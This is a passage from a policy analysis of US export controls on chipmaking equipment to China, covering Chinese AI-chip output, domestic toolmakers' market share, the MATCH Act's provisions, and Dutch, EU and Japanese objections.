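The three estimates differ by a factor of four, but even the highest is less than 6% of the 14 million AI chips that the committee expected American companies to produce and deploy in the United States in 2025. Many of those chips were Nvidia Blackwell processors, which are two to four times as powerful as a 910C.

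The equipment controls may not have caused the whole gap. The third estimate falls in 2026 because it assumes that Huawei would use up its stockpile of high-bandwidth memory and that Chinese companies could not yet make enough to replace it. That memory is the immediate limit in the forecast, and the United States restricted its sale directly in December 2024. The equipment controls contribute by making it harder for CXMT to make the memory itself.

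Export controls on finished chips also affect Chinese chipmaking. Chinese companies that cannot buy Nvidia's best processors have a reason to order Huawei's, which gives SMIC more work. American policy could therefore raise Chinese output of AI chips while leaving China with less total computing power than it would otherwise have had.

### Chinese toolmakers

Chinese companies are taking a larger share of their home market, but estimates of that share depend on what is measured. The research firm MIR, whose data ifeng reports, uses the value of purchases. The Chinese research firm Jiwei also considers the machines installed in fabs.

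| Chinese toolmakers' share in China | Earlier | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All wafer-processing machines, by value | 10% (2021) | 21% |
| Etching machines, by value | 10% (2021) | 37% |
| Cleaning machines, by value | 23% (2021) | 30% |
| Machines installed in fabs | 25% (2024) | 35% |

The last row comes from *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026). Jiwei's own figure by sales value is only about 23%, according to *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026). If the 35% is a count of machines, the average Chinese machine costs a little over half as much as the average foreign one. Chinese companies sell more of the simpler machines and almost no lithography machines, which are the most expensive kind. Foreign companies can therefore still earn more than three-quarters of the money even if a third of the equipment in Chinese fabs is now domestic.

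China has become more self-sufficient in chipmaking equipment, but it still spent more on foreign tools in 2025 than in 2021. If MIR's shares are applied to SEMI's totals, Chinese toolmakers' sales at home rose from about $3 billion to $10 billion over those years, while foreign suppliers' sales in China rose from roughly $27 billion to $39 billion. Chinese toolmakers' gains have come at foreign companies' expense only since 2024, while the total has been flat.

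Chinese companies had 12.6% of the worldwide market for polishing machines in 2025, 10.2% for etching and cleaning, and 9.8% for deposition, according to *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On*, an analysis for CSET by Dohmen and Feldgoise (2026). Their largest gain that year, 2.8 percentage points, was in ion implanters, where their share had fallen over the previous five years. In lithography they had 0.2%. Yole Group also ranks lithography as the type of equipment that domestic companies supply least, and finds Chinese suppliers weak in inspection, ion implantation and the machines that apply photoresist.

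The toolmakers' accounts suggest that they have won some of this business by charging less. Nine of the ten listed companies increased their revenue in the first half of 2026, by between 14% and 49%, but most of their profit margins did not improve, according to *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins* (Hsiao, 2026). The two largest increases in profit owed much to items unrelated to equipment sales. Low margins are a less serious problem for a company with state backing than for an ordinary one. SiCarrier, which has such backing, raised $2.8 billion for a quarter of one of its subsidiaries.

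Market shares don't show which chips the machines help to make. A Chinese etching machine counts the same whether it is used on a 90-nanometre line or a 7-nanometre one. ChinaTalk points out that Chinese etching and deposition machines may also process fewer wafers an hour, even where they are good enough for advanced chips.

Chinese lithography is far behind schedule. A 2015 government roadmap called for Chinese immersion machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. At the end of 2025, SMIC was still testing the Yuliangsheng immersion prototype. The EUV prototype is further from use in a fab. It can produce EUV light, but a production machine must also hold its optics and wafer steady to within a few nanometres, continuously for years.

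### Did the controls create the competition?

Critics of the controls argue that they have mainly pushed China to do without foreign suppliers. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, a CSIS study (Reinsch et al., 2024), says that American restrictions "turbocharged" Chinese efforts to replace American machines and encouraged Chinese fabs to buy from other countries in the meantime. American Affairs (2026) declares that an "era of Chinese ascendancy" in chipmaking equipment has arrived. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has predicted that further American restrictions would have a similar effect, though ASML has a stake in the matter because it would lose sales under them.

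One week after the first study, CSIS published another, *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* (2024), which reached a very different conclusion. It puts more weight on Chinese policies that came before the controls and on how difficult the machines are to make. The dates support this. China's roadmap was seven years old when the United States issued its 2022 rules, and the government's main chip investment fund had already raised $52 billion in two rounds. By one estimate that the House committee cites, Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from 6% in 2020 to 14% in 2023, and part of that rise came before the rules could have had much effect.

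The controls could still speed up a plan that predated them. Previously, a Chinese fab that bought a domestic machine risked its output on an unproven product when a better foreign one was available. The controls made the foreign machine the risky choice, because its supplier might have to stop selling parts or sending engineers. Chinese toolmakers gained customers and, more importantly, the chance to find and fix faults on busy production lines.

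Comparing types of machine gives a rough test of whether the controls sped up China's switch to domestic equipment. In etching, where American companies lead the world and American restrictions are severe, Chinese companies' share of the Chinese market nearly quadrupled in four years. In cleaning, where Japanese companies are strong and could sell more freely, it rose by less than a third. This is what one would expect if the controls did speed up the switch, but it isn't proof, because Chinese companies already had a larger share in cleaning than in etching in 2021, and etching may have attracted more state money.

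In lithography, by contrast, China has almost no share of the market, even though the controls there are the oldest and strictest and Chinese fabs have the greatest need for a domestic supplier. Restricting a machine creates demand for a substitute, but local companies can meet that demand quickly only if they already have most of the necessary skills and parts.

McGuire (2025) and the House committee both want much broader restrictions. McGuire calls controls on equipment and advanced chips one of the most powerful tools the United States has in its competition with China. The committee argues that partial controls give Chinese toolmakers the best conditions for growth, because foreign machines keep the fabs expanding while the restrictions reserve a few types of machine for local companies to master one at a time. It says a broad ban would force the toolmakers to replace everything at once,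 with fewer working fabs to learn in. The committee's account of partial controls fits the record since 2022 well, but its prediction about a broad ban is untested and depends on the Dutch and Japanese governments joining in.

### What would have happened otherwise?

The controls' effect on Chinese chipmaking is hard to measure because no other country with a similar chip industry, one with both heavy state funding and a large home market, can serve as a comparison. Comparing China before and after the controls is not much better, because the AI boom and changes to Chinese subsidies and to controls on finished chips happened in the same years. Fabs also began buying equipment in anticipation of the rules, so the rules affected the "before" period too.

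The controls' effect on SMIC is hard to judge. Without any American controls, SMIC would probably have received the EUV machine it ordered in 2018 and could have bought more, which would have made it easier to produce 5-nanometre chips. But Huawei would probably have stayed with TSMC and would almost certainly have had better chips. SMIC would then have lacked the customer that now pays for its most advanced work, and might have had less reason to use its better machines.

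The lack of EUV explains most of what the teardown found: the extra patterning, the narrow margins for error and probably the small volumes. The Dutch government has blocked EUV since 2019, four years before the three countries reached their agreement. The 2023 agreement extended the limits to immersion machines, but Chinese fabs kept buying many 1980i machines. It stopped sales of ASML's 2050i and 2100i, which align layers more accurately and would have made quadruple patterning easier. The best measure of what the agreement has achieved in advanced logic is how much more SMIC could have made with those two models, but only SMIC has the production data to estimate this.

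## What would the MATCH Act require of allies?

The Dutch and Japanese governments still let their companies sell and service many machines in China that can help make advanced chips. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would set a deadline for allied governments to stop most of this trade. If they missed it, the US Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their companies.

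Stan reports that on 8 December 2026 the House and the Senate each released a draft of the annual defence bill that includes the act in identical wording. A House vote was possible that week, but as of 9 December neither chamber had voted, so the act was not yet law.

### The route through Congress

Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, introduced the bill in the House on 2 April. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed it, lists ten original cosponsors, five from each party. Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced a Senate version on 13 April, and the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, cosponsored it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee then advanced a version of the bill. By July its backers planned to attach it to the Senate's defence bill, according to Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026).

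The defence bill (the National Defense Authorization Act) sets annual military policy, and Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades. Members who want the bill have to accept whatever else is in it, and the president cannot veto individual parts. That gives the MATCH Act a better chance of passing than it would have alone, but exposes it to unrelated disputes. In July Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's defence bill over the war in Iran, and the House passed its own by only 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*).

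The bill gained momentum late in the year because of congressional attention to chips rather than chipmaking machines. According to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026), Congress had begun to examine China's access to Nvidia's AI processors, and the MATCH Act moved forward with two bills on that subject.

### "Key" machines and "key" fabs

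McGuire told Shepardson and Freifeld that the December text is softer than the original bill. The softening began with Baumgartner's 20 April substitute, so the substitute's definitions are probably a better guide to the December text than the original bill's, though the details may have changed again.

The broadest term in the substitute is "applicable item". It means anything that is, or could be made, subject to American export rules, including foreign products that meet any of these tests:

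- American technology or software helped to make the product, or the factory that made it.
- The product has more than zero percent controlled American content.
- It contains a chip that someone presumably designed or made with American technology, software or equipment.

The third test covers nearly every product with electronics in it, not just chipmaking equipment. For example, a Dutch air-conditioning unit with a control chip would meet it.

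"Key chokepoint" equipment is a narrower group, limited to applicable chipmaking machines and components that no "country of concern" produces in high volume and at a quality comparable to the market leader's. The countries of concern are China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and the secretary of state can add others that are under American arms embargoes.

American officials would decide which machines pass this test, but the substitute requires their list to include at least everything in the American entries 3B001 and 3B002 as they stood on 1 January 2026, and every immersion lithography machine. The substitute drops the overlay limits for immersion machines, so a machine too inaccurate for today's control lists would still be covered. The list must also include equipment and parts for which the United States or an ally already presumes denial. Officials must then consider adding components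 such as electrostatic chucks, light sources, lasers and optics. If they leave one out, they must explain why and certify that the government has no information suggesting it belongs on the list.

A "key" facility is one of three things:

- a fab in a country of concern that makes advanced-node chips;
- a facility of SMIC, CXMT or YMTC, which the substitute identifies through a 2022 law on government purchasing;
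- a facility of any equipment maker based in a country of concern.

The second group covers whole companies, so SMIC's 28-nanometre fabs would face the same restrictions as its 7-nanometre ones. It applies only where American end-user or end-use controls were already in force on 1 January 2026. SMIC and YMTC easily meet that condition because they are on the Entity List. CXMT faced mainly the end-use control on advanced fabs, so lawyers could argue about whether the whole company is covered.

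The third group would close the gap that lets Japanese suppliers sell unlisted parts to Chinese toolmakers. A Chinese company that assembles etching machines would count as a key facility even if it had never made a chip.

An existing fab in China is exempt if a company from outside the countries of concern owns and operates it. Samsung could therefore keep equipping its memory fab in Xi'an, subject to the American rules that already apply there. The exemption does not cover fabs built after the act takes effect, and an existing fab would lose its exemption if a Chinese company took it over.

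The bill defines an "allied supplier country" as any country that produces key chokepoint equipment and is not a country of concern. It names no specific countries, but the term could cover Germany as well as the Netherlands and Japan, because the equipment includes components and Zeiss makes ASML's optics in Germany.

### What an ally would have to adopt

Under the substitute, American diplomats would ask each allied supplier country for two sets of controls. The first would be a countrywide control on key chokepoint equipment, with a presumption of denial for exports and a licence requirement for servicing. The second would apply the same rules to any applicable item exported to, or serviced at, key facilities.

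The ally could also use other controls with "the same practical effect". A government that refused every application to sell immersion machines to China might qualify without publishing a presumption of denial. This flexibility helps less with the controls on key facilities, because a government cannot refuse a licence for a product that doesn't need one. Dutch and Japanese catch-all powers over unlisted goods apply only where there is a link to weapons, so each country would probably need a new control based on the buyer.

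The table below compares current Dutch and Japanese rules for some typical sales and services with those in the substitute. The rules in the last column would apply whether the ally adopted them itself or Washington imposed them.

| Sale or service in China | Now | Under the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| ASML 1980i for a Chinese-owned 28-nanometre fab | Dutch licence, probably granted | Presumption of denial |
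| Unlisted Japanese etching machine for SMIC's 28-nanometre fab | Usually no licence | Presumption of denial |
| The same machine for a 28-nanometre fab outside the "key" group | Usually no licence | No change, unless officials add the machine to the key list |
| Japanese electrostatic chuck for a Chinese toolmaker | Usually no licence | Presumption of denial |
| Repair by a Tokyo Electron engineer in a Chinese-owned 14-nanometre fab | Allowed | Licence required |

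The first row matters most for ASML, because the Dutch government still appears to allow sales of the 1980i for older chips. The act would end the distinction between old and new chips for immersion lithography by controlling the machine wherever in China it was going.

The bill defines "servicing" broadly, covering in-person and remote work such as installation, repair, software updates, training, troubleshooting and maintenance advice. An engineer in Veldhoven who helped a Chinese fab by phone would need a licence. The Dutch government already requires licences for parts and software for restricted ASML machines, and the bill would also require them for labour.

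### The timetable

The substitute lays out the following steps, counted from the day the act becomes law:

1. American diplomats immediately begin asking allied governments to adopt the controls.
2. Within 90 days, American officials identify the key equipment and the key facilities.
3. Within 120 days, they report to Congress on the talks and name the allies that have not yet adopted the controls.
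4. Within 240 days, the Commerce Department extends its own controls to all key American equipment and all key facilities. By the same date, officials either certify that every allied supplier country has matched them or give Congress a list of those that have not.
5. The Commerce Department applies American controls to exports from the countries on that list.

The officials in charge are the head of BIS and the secretary of state, who must coordinate with the secretaries of energy and defence.

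The December text gives allies 150 days instead of 240. If the president signed the defence bill on 20 December 2026, for example, their deadline would be 19 May 2027 rather than 17 August.

The 2023 controls suggest that a 150-day deadline would be tight. The talks in Washington ended in an agreement on 27 January 2023. Japan's controls took effect 177 days later and the Dutch controls 217 days later. Both governments would have met a 240-day deadline but missed a 150-day one. Under the act, they would also have to negotiate within the 150 days.

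Governments can impose some controls quickly. The Dutch rule on older immersion machines took effect in September 2024, the day after its publication, but it added machines to an existing list. A control on nearly all goods going to certain Chinese companies would need more legal work, and an ally could hardly draft it until American officials had said which facilities it had to cover.

The Commerce Department could extend the deadline once, by up to 60 days. It would have to certify that the delay served national security and that an allied government was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards controls at least as strict as the American ones. It would also have to explain what it had done to keep Chinese companies from stockpiling equipment in the meantime. Under the substitute, the secretaries of state, defence and energy would all have to agree.

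### If an ally missed the deadline

The Commerce Department could act against a country on the list by removing the exemptions that now spare Dutch and Japanese exporters from the foreign direct product rule, claiming authority over more machines, or restricting what foreign companies may do with American components. It would also have to require an American licence for servicing in key facilities and prohibit exports of applicable items to those facilities.

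Under the bill, American officials "may" lift these controls for exports from an ally that adopts its own. They must first send Congress their evidence and a plan for monitoring the ally's conduct. The bill does not entitle an ally to relief once it has complied.

If the ally were later found to have materially weakened its controls, the American controls would have to return within 60 days of that finding. Baumgartner's substitute counts weakening through "licensing administration policies or practices", so approving too many applications could be enough to bring them back. The Dutch government would keep the formal power to license ASML's exports, but the US government would judge how it used that power. The bill gives allies no similar way to act if the United States approves too many licences for its own companies, though they could argue that looser American practice lowers the standard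 they have to match.

The act would expire five years after becoming law, ending Congress's instructions. The Commerce Department could still keep similar controls in place, because it has permanent authority under the Export Control Reform Act.

### How the versions differ

The table shows the main differences between the five texts. A dash means press accounts of the December text do not mention the point.

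| | House bill, 2 April | Senate bill, 13 April | Committee substitute, 20 April | House amendment, 16 June | Defence bill text, 8 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days | 240 days | 150 days |
| Longest extension | 90 days | 90 days | 60 days | 60 days | — |
| Policy on restricted exports | Denial | Denial | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial | — |
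| Servicing in key fabs | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence | Licence | Licence |
| Chipmakers restricted by name | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong | The same five | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC | — |
| Expiry | 5 years | None | 5 years | 5 years | 5 years |

All five exempt existing foreign-owned fabs in some form.

The original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), uses "covered" where the later House texts use "key", and it applies to much more equipment. Its minimum list includes immersion lithography and equipment for etching at very low temperatures and for making through-silicon vias. It also presumes that everything in 3B993 is covered, which would include the simpler etching machines just below the main American thresholds. The substitute keeps only the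 lithography part of 3B993.

The original bill's definition of a covered facility is broader still. It includes any facility that one of the five chipmakers, or any Chinese equipment maker, has ever owned or controlled. It also includes the facilities of companies that have a joint venture or a research agreement with one of them. This part of the definition has no geographic limit, so read literally, it could restrict a European chipmaker's fabs in Europe because the company had a research agreement with Huawei. The committee's substitute dropped this language.

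It also dropped Huawei and Hua Hong as named companies. Hua Hong's Fab 6 would still count as a key facility if it made 7-nanometre chips, but the company's older fabs could keep buying ordinary equipment. If the December text keeps this change, Hua Hong could move machines between fabs, which the company-wide restriction is meant to prevent at SMIC.

For ASML and Tokyo Electron, the change on servicing may matter as much as the list of machines. A policy of denial would have ended their work in the restricted fabs, while a licence requirement lets a government approve some repairs. However, the substitute leaves the standard for approval unclear. It asks officials to certify each year that servicing applications "are reviewed under the same standard", which could mean the presumption of denial that governs exports, or only that American and allied officials should treat such applications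 alike.

Baumgartner's next version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), made further concessions to allies. It would require American officials to consult them when drawing up the lists, and it cut the minimum list again, to 3B001, 3B002 and immersion lithography. It would also let officials send certifications and reports to Congress confidentially, so an ally could tighten its controls without the United States disclosing it in a public document. All three governments had likewise kept the terms of their 2023 agreement confidential.

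The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) puts more emphasis on diplomacy. It describes a negotiated agreement, with "positive incentives" for allies, as the best and most sustainable route. Officials would assess such incentives, but the act provides no money for them.

The Senate bill also treats each ally separately. Before imposing controls on a country, American officials would have to certify that they had exhausted diplomacy with it and that further delay would materially undermine national security. A reluctant administration could avoid acting by not certifying that it had exhausted diplomacy. Under the House versions, American controls follow automatically unless officials certify that the allies have matched them.

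The Senate bill is more exact about which machines China can already make. A type of machine stays on the list unless Chinese and other adversary producers pass two tests:

- They could supply at least 75% of current demand from the countries of concern.
- Advanced chipmakers elsewhere would be just as willing to use their machine as the market leader's, considering cost, speed, reliability and precision.

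These tests are hard to pass. If Chinese fabs need 100 machines of one type each year and Chinese companies can build only 60, that type stays on the list, however good the Chinese machines are. If they can build 80 but TSMC would still choose an American model, that type also stays on the list. Chinese companies supplied 37% of China's etching machines by value in 2025, so most types of etching machine would probably fail the volume test. The Senate bill also measures China's abilities on the day the act becomes law, so later progress would not take a machine off the list.

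### The supporters' case

The sponsors mainly argue that China should not be able to buy chipmaking equipment it cannot make itself. The Office of Senator Pete Ricketts says the act aims to keep the United States and its partners from selling adversaries "chokepoint" equipment "that they cannot build themselves", and Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* uses the same words. Shepardson and Freifeld report that Baumgartner also presented the act as a way to stop China from buying the most advanced chipmaking machines.

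This principle addresses a common criticism of export controls, that they create a market for Chinese substitutes. If China cannot make a machine in quantity, its fabs have no immediate substitute. This argument is strongest for lithography, where Chinese companies still have almost no market share after years of restrictions. It is weaker for etching and deposition, where Chinese companies already make good machines and could expand before the act expired.

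The bill's sponsors also want to cut Chinese toolmakers off from foreign parts. Baumgartner's substitute declares that these companies should not "utilize or benefit from" American or allied technology. Existing controls on finished machines have given Chinese toolmakers more customers at home, while often leaving them free to buy Japanese components. Cutting off those components would partly address this problem.

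The supporters' second argument is fairness to American companies. Both Senate press releases include a promise to "level the global playing field". The House committee gave the sponsors evidence for this argument by finding that allied companies' sales to listed Chinese buyers had grown while American companies' sales to them had shrunk.

The substitute addresses this concern in two places. It bars the Commerce Department from using the waiver in a way that would harm American companies' technological lead over allied ones. Under another clause, nothing in the act directs officials to impose controls that allies do not match in practice. Equal treatment is a good argument where American and allied companies compete, as Lam Research and Tokyo Electron do in etching. It doesn't justify a ban on ASML's immersion machines, because no American company makes them, so that ban has to be justified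 by what the machines contribute to Chinese chipmaking.

Some of the act's appeal comes from distrust of the executive branch. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* presents the bill as an attempt to put controls into law instead of leaving them to the Commerce Department. BIS can suspend its own regulations at any time, as it did with the Affiliates Rule after trade talks with China. It could not lawfully suspend a duty that Congress imposed, so a president would have less to offer China in the next talks.

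The sponsors also present the deadline as a way to get an agreement, with American controls as the fallback if allies don't agree. Past experience partly supports this, since the Dutch government tightened its controls in 2023 and 2024 after the United States had acted first. But those measures cost ASML little, and a deadline is less likely to win consent to measures that would cost the company a large part of its Chinese business.

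### How much the administration could still decide

On 9 December ASML told members of the Dutch parliament that it was uncertain how the act would be carried out. The uncertainty arises because the House texts require the Commerce Department to act but let officials make many of the decisions that matter most to ASML.

Licensing gives the administration the most discretion. It could still approve some sales under a presumption of denial, and the substitute does not define what would justify an exception. A president who wanted to ease the controls as part of a trade deal could tell officials to approve more licences without changing the regulations. By contrast, the AI Overwatch Act, another bill in the December package, orders the department to refuse licences to Chinese companies for the most powerful AI chips, according to Stan. The original MATCH Act had a similar "policy of denial".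 Congress has therefore given up some of the protection that the bill's supporters wanted against such a deal.

Officials would also judge whether an ally's controls had "the same practical effect". Suppose the Netherlands refused all sales of immersion machines to China but kept licensing ASML to do ordinary servicing for SMIC. A demanding administration could report to Congress that the Dutch had not complied, while a lenient one could certify that they had, particularly if the United States was also approving some servicing. If the December text keeps the June provision on confidential reports, outsiders might never see the officials' reasoning.

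The clause against unmatched controls adds another uncertainty, because it could give an unwilling administration a reason to do less. The clause is probably meant to protect Lam Research and Applied Materials from losing sales to rivals. By the deadline, the Commerce Department has to tighten the rules for American companies and extend them to uncooperative allies. But if ASML defied the American rules with the Dutch government's support, allied controls would not have the same practical effect as American ones. The department could then argue that the act did not require it to restrict American companies either.

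Congress would find it hard to make the department carry out the act, because the House texts contain no penalty for missing a deadline. They also apply a section of the Export Control Reform Act that exempts export controls from most of the ordinary rules on public comment and judicial review. Neither American competitors seeking stricter controls nor ASML seeking looser ones could easily sue the department. The main check would be the reports that officials must send to two congressional committees, which Congress could follow with hearings or a stricter law.

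The administration has less freedom over the basic list of machines. Under the substitute and the June amendment, it could not remove immersion lithography or anything in 3B001, even if it thought China could already make an equivalent. Shepardson and Freifeld report McGuire's view that the December text would still block several critical tools that companies may now export to China, because it would bar the use of American technology in them. To allow those sales to continue, the administration would have to approve them one licence at a time and certify to Congress each year that it was still reviewing applications with a presumption of denial.

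## Why do the Netherlands and Japan resist going further?

The MATCH Act would let Washington overrule Dutch and Japanese licensing decisions, and it would end much of ASML's business in China. The Dutch government has publicly objected to both for most of 2026. Japan's government has said very little in public, although its equipment makers also depend on Chinese customers. Both countries also fear retaliation from China, which supplies materials that their industries need.

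### The Dutch objection

The Dutch cabinet's main argument is that each country is responsible for its own export-control law, so the Netherlands opposes laws that reach into other countries. Sjoerdsma (2026) made this argument to parliament on 12 May in *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*. Dutch officials had already raised this objection with members of Congress and the US administration.

The minister also defended Dutch licensing, writing that under the EU's dual-use regulation, policy is neutral between countries, officials judge each application on its merits, and export control is not an export ban. Taken literally, this rules out the act's central requirement, a presumption of denial for every listed item going to China. But the Dutch government has granted no licence to export an EUV machine to China since 2019, so case-by-case review can produce the same result as a ban when the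 government wants one.

Dutch objections hardened as the bill advanced. In June, Sjoerdsma said in Washington that export control works best when countries cooperate "out of conviction" and that the matter concerned "the core of our economy" (NL Times, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*, 2026). By November, his ministry was calling extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). On 7 December, he said that the Netherlands "cannot accept this law coming into effect" (Darroch, *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*, 2026). He cut short a visit to Qatar to spend two days lobbying in Washington.

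The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" before a technology summit that France and the Netherlands hosted on 2 December. The quotation comes from *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), published by the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online, but The Hague Insider used the same words in a headline. Jetten then announced a direct appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026).

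The Dutch government dislikes the contents of the act as well as the threat behind it. Sjoerdsma told parliament in November that the restrictions go "far, far too far" and that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all, Quell reports. The Dutch could adopt the controls themselves, as they did with the older immersion machines in 2024, but they would probably refuse even a more polite request.

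He also accused Washington of a double standard, because it lets Nvidia sell some advanced AI chips to China while asking allies for tighter controls. "That doesn't add up," he said, according to the Dutch news agency ANP. Ma (2026) relayed the remark in English in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The Trump administration did allow Nvidia to resume some high-end sales in return for a 25% fee, according to the Centre for European Reform's *US-China tech rivalry*.

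American officials could answer that controls should be stricter on lithography machines than on chips because each machine helps make chips for decades. That distinction is fair, but it doesn't explain why the Dutch should give up sales to limit China's computing power while the United States takes a share of the proceeds from increasing it. The Dutch objection would be much weaker if Congress passed the AI Overwatch Act in the same package, since that bill would stop sales of the most powerful chips.

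### The European Commission

On 30 November the Netherlands raised the bill at a meeting of EU trade ministers. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Netherlands, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua that cites Politico. Several ministers also raised the bill with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, who joined by video. Germany has its own reasons for concern because ASML buys optics from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, both German companies. Zeiss warned that the measures would place a disproportionate burden on European companies.

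The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said after the meeting that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed", and offered to deepen coordination with Washington "on an equal footing". dpa-AFX's *EU warnt USA vor Zwangsmaßnahmen gegen Chipausrüster* (2026) reports that the EU says it shares the American aim but objects to coercion.

Šefčovič called the EU's controls "effective" and said there was "no leakage", according to Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026). There is no public proof of a large illegal diversion of Dutch machines, so he may be right if "leakage" means illegal diversion. But the act's supporters complain mainly about sales and repairs that Dutch law allows, and these can supply SMIC even if the controls work exactly as intended. The Commission is also poorly placed to judge, because national governments issue the licences.

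It is less clear how far the EU would retaliate. In June Sjoerdsma (2026) told parliament that European law offers ways to soften the effect of foreign laws, but refused to speculate about using them. By late November he was considering countermeasures. Using the EU's anti-coercion instrument requires a qualified majority, normally 15 of the 27 member states with 65% of the population. The Netherlands and the five countries that spoke up for it have about 45% of the population. They would need nine more governments, and voting for tariffs is much harder than supporting a complaint at a meeting.

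### Japan's silence

Japan's trade ministry, METI, does not seem to have made a public case against the bill comparable to the Dutch one. This is weak evidence of what the Japanese government thinks, because it often handles disputes with Washington privately and has never published the terms of the 2023 agreement.

Some evidence suggests that Japan has resisted earlier requests. In September 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that Chinese officials had repeatedly threatened Japan with economic retaliation if it further restricted the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment. Toyota, which makes no chip equipment, had privately told the government that China might cut off minerals needed to make cars. Toyota's objection seems to have mattered most in Tokyo, and Japan did not ban servicing.

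Several differences may explain why Japan is quieter than the Netherlands. Japan relies on American forces to defend it against China, which makes a public quarrel with Washington riskier. It has no equivalent of the EU's legal instruments and no bloc of neighbours to support it. Its commercial case is also harder to make, because Tokyo Electron competes directly with the American companies at the centre of the act's fairness argument, while ASML mostly does not.

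Japan can also benefit from the Dutch campaign without joining it. The bill treats all allied supplier countries alike, so if Jetten and Sjoerdsma persuade Congress to soften it, that would help Tokyo Electron too. This is an inference, and Japan may be lobbying hard in private.

### What the companies would lose

ASML earned about €27 billion in China over three years, which was between 26% and 36% of its revenue each year, according to NOS figures reported by NL Times. ASML expects China to account for around 20% of its revenue in 2026. Other suppliers are similarly dependent on China, though the figures below cover different periods.

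| Company | China's share of revenue | Period |
|---|---|---|
| ASML | about 20% | 2026, company forecast |
| ASM International | 20–30% | 2025, company forecast |
| Tokyo Electron | 27% | first quarter of 2026 |
| Applied Materials | about 30% | 2025 fiscal year |
| KLA | about 33% | 2025 fiscal year |
| Lam Research | about 34% | 2025 fiscal year |

Nikon as a whole has less to lose, because it earns more revenue from cameras than from lithography. But its lithography business is much smaller than ASML's, so losing even a few Chinese orders for immersion machines would matter to that division.

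Estimates of what the act would cost ASML vary because they assume different restrictions:

- The usual figure for lost servicing is $1–1.5 billion, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), which summarises an article in *Het Financieele Dagblad*.
- JP Morgan cut its forecast of ASML's 2028 revenue by 10% in early December 2026, expecting Chinese demand for the less advanced machines to dry up.
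- Bank of America's estimate for losing both immersion sales and servicing in China is 14–15% of revenue.
- Critics of the bill put up to $9 billion of Chinese sales at risk, which is close to everything ASML sells there.

IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) attributes the 14–15% figure to ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, and says it is for a servicing ban alone, which would also cut operating income by 16–17%. The figure can't be for servicing alone, because China would then have to account for half of ASML's servicing revenue worldwide. It makes sense as an estimate for sales and servicing together.

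ASML's revenue was €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, a 10% loss would be about €4.7 billion a year and a 15% loss about €7 billion. ASML might lose some of this revenue even without the act. IO+ reports that the memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough of ASML's deep ultraviolet machines for three years of expansion. If so, they would soon be buying fewer of them.

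#### Would ASML do less research?

Opponents of the act argue that lost sales would weaken the companies that keep the West ahead in technology. The Hague Insider summarises the Dutch parliament's letter to Congress as a warning that Washington could undermine the technological advantage it wants to protect.

The argument that equipment makers need Chinese revenue to fund research is weak for ASML at present. The company spent about €4.3 billion on research in 2024, less than its €5 billion net profit in the third quarter of 2026 alone, so it could lose all of its Chinese revenue and still fund its research. AI chipmakers elsewhere are also ordering more machines, so some of the capacity that now serves China could serve them. The argument would be stronger in a downturn, when Chinese orders have tended to sustain equipment makers. It is also stronger for smaller suppliers, which have fewer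 other customers and less profit to spare.

John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, argues that ASML's revenue from China is temporary in any case. According to IO+, he told *Het Financieele Dagblad* that China will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually drive the company from the market. ASML replies that restrictions make this happen sooner. They could both be right, and their disagreement is about whether ASML would earn more in China before a local rival appears with the act or without it. So far, the evidence favors ASML's commercial argument, because China has bought its machines for years while China's own lithography industry has stayed tiny.

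#### The American precedent

American chip equipment makers have already faced losses comparable to those that analysts now predict for ASML, and their government paid them no compensation. In late 2022 Lam Research warned investors that the October rules would cost it $2–2.5 billion in 2023. Applied Materials expected to lose as much as $2.5 billion and KLA up to $900 million, bringing the combined expected loss to more than $5 billion.

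American toolmakers' sales to restricted Chinese companies fell, but their total sales to China recovered and then grew because fabs making older chips bought so much equipment. China therefore still provides around a third of their revenue, even though they face the strictest controls of the three countries.

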